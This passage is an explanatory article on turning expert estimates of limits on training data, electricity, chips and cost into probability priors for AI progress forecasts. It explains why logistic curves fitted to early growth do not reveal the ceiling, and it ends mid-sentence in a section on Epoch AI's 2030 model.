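# Turning expert estimates of hard limits into priors for AI forecasts

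## What a ceiling does in an AI forecast, and why past growth rarely reveals it

Forecasts of AI progress often come from quantitative models that project the drivers of progress, such as computing power, data, electricity and research effort, and convert the result into a date or a level of ability. Several of these inputs have grown exponentially for years, but none can do so forever, so the modeller has to include a ceiling. A ceiling is the level beyond which a quantity in the model cannot grow because of physics, supply or cost.

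AI forecasts commonly use training compute as an input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run, the long computation that adjusts a large AI model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Runs differ so much in size that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run 100 times larger than another is two orders of magnitude larger.

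*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a small model of this kind. It forecasts the "time horizon", a measure from the research non-profit METR of the length of software task, timed on human professionals, that an AI system completes with a 50% chance of success. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms, and the algorithms improve with the compute that developers spend on experiments. Because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model makes the two growth rates proportional, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. The paper then applies the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown, without any hard limit on compute, delays month-long tasks at 50% reliability from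 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. These results assume that compute remains the bottleneck, since the model rules out AI systems speeding up AI research without more compute.

Nobody knows where the ceiling on training compute lies, so a careful modeller enters a probability distribution instead of a single number. Forecasters usually describe a distribution by its quantiles. A quantity has a 5% chance of falling below its 5% quantile, a 50% chance of falling below its median, and a 95% chance of falling below its 95% quantile. To use invented numbers, a forecaster might put the median for the largest feasible training run at 10^30 FLOP, with 5% and 95% quantiles of 10^28 and 10^33. A distribution is called a prior if the forecaster holds it before seeing the data that would settle the question.

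"Calibrate" has two meanings in this field. Modellers calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until its output matches measurements. People who study expert judgement call an expert well calibrated when events to which the expert gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and they check this with questions whose answers they know. Calling the first "fitting" and the second "statistical accuracy" avoids confusion. A model that fits the data well may not identify the process that produced them. The ecological study *Inferring birth versus death dynamics for ecological interactions in stochastic heterogeneous populations* (2024) gives a simple example. A standard population model can match growth curves whether an interaction between species acts on births or on deaths, because the curves record only the net result.

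### Physics, supply and cost

Some ceilings follow from physical law. For example, signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, no matter how much anyone spends. These limits do not change, but they can be so far above present levels that something else stops growth first.

Limited supply can end growth. For example, a grid can deliver only so much electricity by 2030, and factories can make only so many chips by then. A supply ceiling needs a date because new power stations and factories raise it. Cost can also end growth if nobody will pay for a next step that physics and supply would allow.

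The world airspeed record shows two kinds of ceiling at work together. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, describes three or four generations of aircraft engine. Each improved until it reached its limits, and a better one replaced all but the last, which topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Faster aircraft would have needed another new technology, and there was no economic or regulatory will to develop it. Predicting the record would therefore have required an economic judgment about whether a successor would be developed, as well as an engineering estimate of the last engine's top speed.

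A hard bound can also be certain without being the ceiling a forecaster needs. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a disease cannot infect more people than the population P. In the simplest epidemic model, though, herd immunity arrives once P(1 − 1/R0) people have had the disease, where R0 is the number of people each case infects at the start. That is half the population if R0 is 2, and three quarters if R0 is 4. Early in an outbreak, when the figure would be most useful, R0 is very uncertain. Similarly, an expert asked "what is the limit on training runs?" could reasonably answer with a physical bound, a supply estimate for some year, or a guess about budgets, and these may differ by orders of magnitude.

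### The logistic curve

The standard formula for growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here y is the quantity at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate while y is still tiny, and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of K. At t₀ the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, so t₀ is its inflection point. Differentiating gives dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), which means that the proportional growth rate at any moment is

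r(1 − y/K).

The ceiling affects growth only through the ratio y/K. If K is 100 times today's level, that ratio is 0.01 and growth is 1% slower than with no ceiling. If K is 1,000 times today's level, growth is 0.1% slower.

Suppose, purely as an example, that a quantity stands at 1 today and its underlying growth is fourfold a year, so that r = ln 4, or about 1.39. Three possible histories and futures then look like this:

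| Years from today | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0625 | 0.0626 | 0.0631 |
| −1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 4 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

Five years out, the two ceilings give results that differ by more than a factor of five. But over the past, the curve with a ceiling at 100 never differs from a pure exponential through today's point by more than about 1%, however long the record. This comparison holds r fixed. A modeller also has to fit r, and a slightly different r will absorb part of that 1%.

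Real measurements of AI progress are much rougher. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's error bars have typically been about a factor of two in each direction. The analyst's choices also affect the estimates. A March note from METR (2026) reports that capping task length at eight hours lowers the estimated horizon by 10 to 15%. Estimates of compute are also inexact. To convert OpenAI's spending into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips the company used, what they cost, and how heavily it used them.

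An error of constant proportion would do little harm, since it shifts the whole curve up or down without bending it. Errors that vary from one data point to the next are a bigger problem. If each point had an independent error of 10%, it would take 100 measurements at today's level to reduce the error of their average to 1%, the size of the effect in question. For a ceiling 1,000 times away it would take 10,000 measurements, and METR's whole record covers a few dozen models.

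### Why better data would not be enough

Sandberg and colleagues show that even data without noise may not reveal a ceiling. They write growth as a rate k multiplied by a damping term H, which starts at 1 and falls to zero as the quantity nears its ceiling. In the logistic curve, H falls in a straight line from the start, so a few perfect measurements would in principle reveal where it reaches zero. But a real process need not slow down this way. If H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, growth is purely exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before it could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Statisticians call such a ceiling unidentifiable.

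The first buyers of a new technology are enthusiasts, and most later buyers may well differ from them. If so, early adoption data carry no information about where sales will level off. A modeller can always fit a logistic curve and get a number for the ceiling, K, but the number's precision comes from the formula rather than the data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

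*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) finds that in biological growth models, too, early data do not identify the ceiling of a logistic curve while the quantity is far below it. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that data reaching into the middle of the curve make the ceiling identifiable but leave an "extremely wide confidence region" around it.

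Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, tested how much of an S-curve one has to see to estimate its ceiling. They carried out some 35,000 fits on artificial data, varying the noise and the length of the record. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence level as 95%. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting methods, calls the 1994 study unique.

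An error of 20% would be small for an AI forecast, but the rule applies only after half the curve is visible, when growth is already within a factor of two of the ceiling. If training runs can still grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, forecasters have seen 1% of the curve or less.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, who by his own count had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. He compensates by fitting several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics and found that the estimated inflection point stays close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrives. They also found that early estimates of the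 ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and they advise treating these estimates as a lower bound.

Since the 1950s, forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, on the sound assumption that the supply is finite, but production kept rising. A July 2020 paper fitted a logistic model to Covid-19 data and predicted a final total of 14.12 million infections worldwide; a year later the count was at least ten times that. Judgement can fail in the same way without any curve fitting, so replacing a fitted ceiling with an expert's guess may not avoid the error. Alexander's post describes official forecasters who predicted year after year that new solar installations would level off, while installations kept growing.

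Outside knowledge does help in estimating a ceiling, but some of that help can come from a prior that already confines the ceiling to a narrow range. In one test, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, the last of them at 27% of the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. Both averages are close to the true value, but the prior for the ceiling was uniform from 0 to 2, so it was centred on the right answer and no estimate could be more than twice the true value. A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling by several orders of magnitude has no such prior.

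### S-curves fitted to AI data

The 2026 argument about AI capabilities followed this pattern closely. METR had reported that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. On their curve, progress was fastest at the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

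They also offered an explanation based on a second model, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning". Reasoning here means the trained behavior of working through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying models and June 2026 for reasoning. A product of staggered S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep arriving, so on this account continued growth depends on further breakthroughs.

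The single S-curve matched the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. The authors say this comparison is unfair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon while they fitted the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few latest models. They also tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. They present a levelling-off as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and do not claim to have refuted exponential growth, although a later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, has the blunter title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

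Alexander replied that the next model to come out landed well above their curve. One point with wide error bars is modest evidence. But the fitted date was already weak evidence, because the work of Modis and of Sandberg and colleagues suggests that fitting an S-curve to a process that is still accelerating will tend to put the inflection point in the recent past. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says it doesn't fit a logistic curve because growth shows no sign of slowing and because, with only the left side of the curve to go on, small differences in the data yield "wildly different asymptotes". That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

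The most useful reply, a 2026 reanalysis titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two accelerating forms and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. AI systems reach month-long tasks in September 2028 on the exponential curve and in November 2027 on one of the accelerating curves. They almost never reach them on the curve that levels off. The author remarks that "your priors rule here" when choosing between the curves.

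A stricter method is to fit curves to earlier data and test them on later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three, including METR's horizon. This counts against the claim that the slowdown had already begun. But all eight candidate curves had a constant or rising rate of progress and no ceiling, so the test could not have located one.

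METR's series ended in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Ge and colleagues' second model diverges from METR's exponential only from about July 2026, so the data end too early to show which is more accurate.

A ceiling is also hard to read off a chart like this because equal steps on its scale can differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer, so a tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result means that a flattening on the chart could reflect harder tasks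 as well as slower progress.

### What depends on the choice

If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, raising its ceiling K by a factor of f delays the date at which the ceiling binds by ln f / ln g years. A ceiling 100 times higher therefore binds 3.3 years later (ln 100 / ln 4) if the quantity grows fourfold each year, and 6.6 years later if it doubles each year. A forecaster who knows little about K can easily put its 5% and 95% quantiles four orders of magnitude apart, which gives a 6.6-year range in the date even at fourfold growth.

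A ceiling can delay a milestone or, more seriously, make it impossible to reach by adding compute. If a milestone needs 1,000 times today's training compute and the ceiling is 100 times, it can be reached only through better algorithms, if at all. The probability that more compute alone never reaches the milestone is therefore roughly the share of the prior for the ceiling that lies below the requirement.

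Several neutral priors can represent ignorance about a ceiling, and they conflict. For the ceiling's level, Sandberg and colleagues mention a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long upper tail, whose median is twice the current value. It gives only a 1% chance that the ceiling is more than 100 times today's level. Alexander applies the same kind of distribution to time, so a trend that nobody understands should last about as long again as it already has. For AI, counting from 2019, that means roughly seven more years. At fourfold annual growth, a quantity would increase about 16,000-fold in that time. The typical ceilings under the two priors therefore differ by nearly four orders of magnitude.

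Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is to build as much knowledge of the field as possible into good priors. In AI, much of that knowledge belongs to people who build chips, plan power grids and assemble training data. Few of them have ever had to state it as a probability distribution, so forecasters still need a way to get a distribution for K.

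## What experts say about limits on data, electricity and chips

Text, electricity and chips are the inputs that people most often expect to halt the growth of training compute. Part of each limit is fixed, but a larger part depends on effort, money and the date. Published estimates often mix the two. They also tend to cover whether an input will run short by 2030 if present trends continue, while a modeller needs the ceiling itself, which is harder to estimate.

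### The stock of human text

Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about 0.8 words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, heavily revised in 2024) estimates how many tokens of public human-written text exist. The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1,200 billion), then multiplies by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divides by about 4 bytes per token. Simulating the uncertainty in each factor gives 510 trillion tokens (95% interval 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). Most of that spread comes from the number of pages.

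The study also estimates the size of a smaller and a larger body of text than Google's index. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, holds about 3,100 trillion, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. That interval is much tighter than the one for Google's index, although the method is cruder. The study estimated how much text people uploaded in 2024 and scaled it by the number of internet users in other years, assuming that output per user stayed constant. The interval reflects uncertainty only in the factors that the study varied, so anyone turning it into a prior has reason to widen it.

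These counts don't measure how much text a training run can use. Much web text is of poor quality. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues were 95% certain that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is usable without much loss of performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times. Earlier experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by at most 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take so many passes that training would be very inefficient. The geometric midpoints of the two resulting ranges are 20% and a factor of about 3.9, so the adjustments nearly cancel, and the effective stock is around 400 trillion tokens.

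At the time, the largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. A fortyfold increase at that pace takes a little over four years, and the study's median date for using up the stock is 2028, within a range of 2026 to 2032. The original 2022 version had expected high-quality language data to run out before 2026. The estimate moved by years because advances in technique changed the evidence on which text is useful, while the amount of text in the world changed little. Experiments in 2023 found that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections such as books, and that repeated text kept much of its value.

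### From tokens to FLOP

A model of training compute needs the data limit in FLOP, and two rules of thumb supply the conversion. Training a model with N parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations. A given amount of compute goes furthest when the developer uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

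A stock of 500 trillion tokens therefore allows a training run of 0.3 × (5 × 10^14)², or about 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues use a stock of 400 trillion tokens, which allows about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the figure they report.

Because the formula squares D, a tenfold error in tokens becomes a hundredfold error in FLOP. The 95% interval for Google's index spans a factor of 16 in tokens but a factor of about 260 in FLOP, from 5 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^30. A forecaster who elicits a range in tokens and forgets to square it will get a prior for compute that is half as wide as it should be in orders of magnitude.

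Developers can choose a ratio other than the 20 tokens per parameter in the second rule. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train a smaller model on more text than the rule advises, which they call overtraining. With r tokens per parameter, the conversion becomes C = 6D²/r. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold overtraining reasonable and expected it to make the text run out a year earlier, at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put overtraining in frontier models at up to 100 times. At 100 times, r is 2,000 and one pass over 500 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure for 20 tokens per parameter.

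Overtraining makes a developer run short of text sooner, but the developer can then return to a larger model with fewer tokens per parameter. Enlarging the model also lets a developer spend more than 0.3D² FLOP on the same text, though each extra FLOP improves the model less. The data limit on compute is therefore soft, and an expert has to know how much efficiency must be lost before the limit counts as reached.

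### Repeated and synthetic text

The assumed gain from repeating data matters a great deal because it is squared too. If Villalobos and colleagues had kept the factor of 15 instead of cutting it to 5, the upper end of their range would have been nine times higher in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that Muennighoff's team found about four passes, or epochs, over the same text to be almost as good as training on fresh text. Worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes, and gains ended at 40.

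Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on the same text for up to 16 epochs, and trained matching models once on fresh text. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total including repeats, and U_eq the amount of fresh text that gives the same result as the repeated run, then the average value of a repeated token is

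η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as good as fresh text, and 0 means that it is worthless. For a second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02. It fell to one half after four or five epochs when the model had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when it had 300. The fitted rule puts this halfway point at 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, with almost no dependence on model size.

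They also found a limit closer to a real ceiling. With a fixed pool of 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves predict the best result at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and predict that using more compute for a larger model or more epochs makes the model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare did worse than a single pass over the same text. Older formulas cannot represent this harm because they treat repeated text as a smaller quantity of fresh text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the older kind of ceiling, a level of effective data that extra epochs cannot exceed.

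If the small-model pattern held for the whole web, 5.5 epochs over a fifth of its 510 trillion tokens, or about 100 trillion, would take about 9 × 10^28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. That is within a factor of two of the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, but it extrapolates to a model some 75,000 times larger than the largest in the experiment. The limit on epochs may also rise with scale. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that larger datasets can be repeated more times before repetition stops helping, both in a mathematical analysis of a simple statistical model and in experiments with language models.

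Other kinds of data could raise the ceiling further, but estimates from the same research group disagree about how much. Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, put the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, and concluded that this would not prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, suggests that images, video and audio might multiply the public stock tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. Adding Villalobos and colleagues' figures to the text on Google's index raises the token count about fourfold and the compute ceiling about 18-fold, while a tenfold increase in tokens raises the compute ceiling a hundredfold. Both calculations assume that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text, which nobody has established.

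Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write, has no fixed supply. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is unclear how much models can learn from such text. Repeated training on model output can make a model's writing more uniform and less realistic, but synthetic data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to generate trillions of tokens for training its R1 reasoning model. Epoch AI says that data may never become a general bottleneck if this approach also works well in subjects where answers can't be checked this way.

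Patel and Han paired each year's public training methods with each year's public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better models and methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They point out that if synthetic data adds little, progress from better data will stall, because people can improve a fixed body of text only so far. They did not test synthetic data, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

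Few experts have given probabilities for these limits. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10% chance that a lack of data would cause scaling to stagnate. The estimate does not specify when or at what level scaling would stagnate, so a modeller cannot place it on a distribution for K.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

If a shortage of text were already limiting models, they should now be improving only slowly at predicting text, which is the task they learn in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. OpenAI released a direct measurement of this in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the log-perplexity of the company's models before their later training. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that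 actually came next, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A lower value means better prediction.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

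Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to the series at the end of 2025 would probably have found a limit close to the level at that time, and the next few models would have proved that limit wrong.

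There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. OpenAI measured loss on a small body of its own code that it had kept out of training. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time.

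The cause of the acceleration matters more for a prior than its exact size. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. If so, the fast fall is a one-time catch-up and weak evidence about the rate to expect in 2027. Pachocki, more optimistic, writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

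On either account, the limited supply of text had not stopped pretraining from improving by late 2026, so forecasters should put somewhat less probability on the lowest data ceilings. They can't tell from this where the ceiling is, because OpenAI disclosed neither the size of its datasets nor the compute behind each model. Raschka says he would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that, readers can't tell whether the gains came from more text, synthetic text, larger models or better methods. The loss was also measured on code, for which developers can most easily generate and check synthetic examples, so loss on ordinary prose might have improved more or less than this.

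### Electricity

A training run can use only as much electricity as developers can bring to their data centres by a given date. Physical laws set no limit low enough to matter for these forecasts. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), from a research institute for the electricity industry, put the largest training runs at 100 to 150 megawatts in August 2025. It projects 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, comparable with the output of several large power stations.

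The power that a run needs equals its compute divided by the product of the hardware's energy efficiency and the length of the run. EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency improves by 33 to 52%, and runs lengthen by 10 to 20%. Under these assumptions, power needs grow by a factor of between 2.3 (4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20)) and 2.9 (4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10)) a year, compared with 2.2 in the past. The rate rises mainly because EPRI expects the length of runs, now over 100 days, to increase more slowly than before. If a run lasts too long, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake it.

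The 4 gigawatt figure is the power demand that follows if compute keeps growing on trend. A utility could in principle supply more or less, so it would be a mistake to enter the figure in a model as a ceiling. EPRI's report is mostly about what the industry would have to build.

The same report allows a rough conversion from power to FLOP. It estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP on a cluster with a peak capacity of 150 megawatts. If the run lasted 100 days at full power, it used 1.3 × 10^15 joules, or about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 4 gigawatts for 100 days would support about 10^28 FLOP. Five years of EPRI's assumed gains in efficiency and duration would raise this to between 7 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^29. Because compute is proportional to power in this conversion, a tenfold error in power produces a tenfold error in compute. In orders of magnitude, an expert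 who is equally unsure about tokens and gigawatts is therefore twice as unsure about the compute ceiling implied by tokens as about the one implied by power.

Shortages of electricity for AI are mostly local. Epoch AI projects that AI data centres will use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030 if trends continue, though it says elsewhere in the same report that the share could easily exceed 2%. Both are small shares of the world's supply, but the cluster that trained Grok 3 drew 5% of the Memphis utility's peak power, and new transmission lines can take many years to plan and build.

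Developers can get around a slow grid by supplying their own power, as xAI did in Memphis with gas generators while it waited for a larger connection, or by splitting a training run between sites. According to EPRI, developers have synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, and greater distances may be possible. Both options cost money, so the electricity limit depends in part on how much developers will pay.

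EPRI expects AI data centres in the United States to grow from 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to more than 50 by 2030, and it reports that estimates based on chip deliveries, company spending and data-centre plans agree fairly well. Agreement between EPRI and Epoch AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI prepared EPRI's graphs and maintains the data on training runs behind them. The study of text by Villalobos and colleagues also came from Epoch AI, so one research group is the source of many of the standard figures for both data and power. A forecaster who pooled EPRI, Epoch AI and the Villalobos study as three independent experts would get a prior that is too narrow.

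Epoch AI sees "no single compelling argument" against growth continuing to 2030, when the largest run would use about 10^29 FLOP. As a prior, this gives a low probability to any ceiling that binds before 10^29 FLOP, which informs the lower tail but leaves the median and upper tail open. Epoch AI's report describes the 2030 run as 1,000 times the size of today's largest, but 10^29 FLOP is only 250 times EPRI's estimate for Grok 3, so an expert who thinks in multiples of "today's models" has to be told which model is meant.

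### Chips

The best-known physical limit on computer chips comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, so the minimum at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that kept all its intermediate results and ran its steps backwards could in theory go below it, though nobody has built a practical one. Cooling the chip lowers the bound, but refrigeration takes energy.

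Present hardware is far from Landauer's limit. The Grok 3 figures above imply about 3 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, a billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. A FLOP erases many bits, but if we assume 1,000 for illustration, the gap is still a factor of a million. At that 1,000-bit limit, a 4-gigawatt run of 100 days could perform about 10^34 FLOP. This is five orders of magnitude above the largest run that Epoch AI projects for 2030, so Landauer's bound, though certain, adds almost no information to a forecast of the next decade.

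A limit on the present way of making chips is much nearer. Transistors switch by moving charge in and out of tiny capacitors and along wires, which uses far more energy than erasing a bit. Epoch AI, citing a 2023 analysis by Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, says AI hardware can improve by at least another factor of 50. At EPRI's assumed rates of 33 to 52% a year, a factor of 50 would last nine to fourteen years. Part of those yearly gains comes from using fewer bits for each number, and that part must end because a number needs at least one bit. Epoch AI adds that problems could arise sooner in practice, as they did for ordinary processors when the power each transistor needed stopped falling in proportion to its area.

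"At least 50" is again a lower bound. A modeller could easily mistake it for a best guess and use it as the median for K, which would impose a ceiling that the source does not support. The figure also applies only to present transistor designs, and a new kind of switch could raise it, as new engines raised the airspeed record.

For the next few years, the number of chips matters more than their efficiency. Production depends on several steps with limited capacity besides making the processor. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory to supply data quickly enough, and manufacturers join the two in a delicate process called advanced packaging. Only a handful of companies can make the memory or do the packaging at scale. A shortage at any step limits the output of finished chips until someone builds more capacity, which usually takes years. These limits therefore constrain forecasts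 for next year much more tightly than forecasts for 2035.

Epoch AI expects the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, while the compute of the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. It considers this possible because a frontier run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But if both trends continue for five years, one run would need between 40% and 120% of all the leading AI chips in the world. If runs also get 10 to 20% longer each year, the share falls to roughly a sixth to three quarters. Any one run seems unlikely to get so large a share, because several companies compete for these chips and also need them to serve customers. So either chip production speeds up or the growth of training runs slows around the end of the decade. This makes the 10^29 FLOP projection more doubtful than Epoch AI's discussion suggests.

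Money may set the limit before production does. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster for the largest training run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of current annual US GDP. It names investment as the largest uncertainty in its forecast. Spending plans were consistent with the trend until 2028, and growth after that depends on whether investors expect AI to earn enough. An engineer with expertise in chips or power grids may have no special insight into that question.

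The table collects the main figures. The FLOP values for text assume 20 tokens per parameter.

| Limit | Kind | Range of estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text on Google's index | Supply, slow growth | 130–2,100 trillion tokens, or 5 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP | Villalobos and colleagues |
| The same text after filtering and repetition | Supply and technique | About 400 trillion tokens, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP | Villalobos and colleagues |
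| Public human text, 2025 estimate | Supply | 100–1,000 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Repetition of text | Technique | Repeats worth half of fresh text after 4 to 10 epochs, in small models | Chai and Xiong |
| Power for one training run in 2030 | Demand forecast, no ceiling given | More than 4 gigawatts | EPRI |
| Efficiency of AI hardware | Present chip technology | At least 50 times better | Epoch AI, citing Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu |
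| Energy to erase one bit | Physics | 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature | Landauer's principle |
| Installed AI chips | Supply, dated | Growth of 2.3-fold a year, with one run using 2.5% in 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cluster for the largest run of 2030 | Cost | About $200 billion on trend | Epoch AI |

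## How AI forecasters have turned estimates into distributions

AI forecasters have usually been the ones to turn experts' ranges, projections and lower bounds into probability distributions. They read reports, talk to a few specialists, settle on a range and choose a distribution to cover it. Two forecasts document these steps well enough to follow from start to finish. One estimates the largest training run that will be possible in 2030, and the other how far AI software can still improve.

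### Epoch AI's model of training runs in 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The article models four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and the "latency wall", which comes from delays inside a computing cluster.

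A model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one batch before it begins the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and at every layer the chips spend time exchanging results. A run therefore lasts at least

T = t × L × D / B

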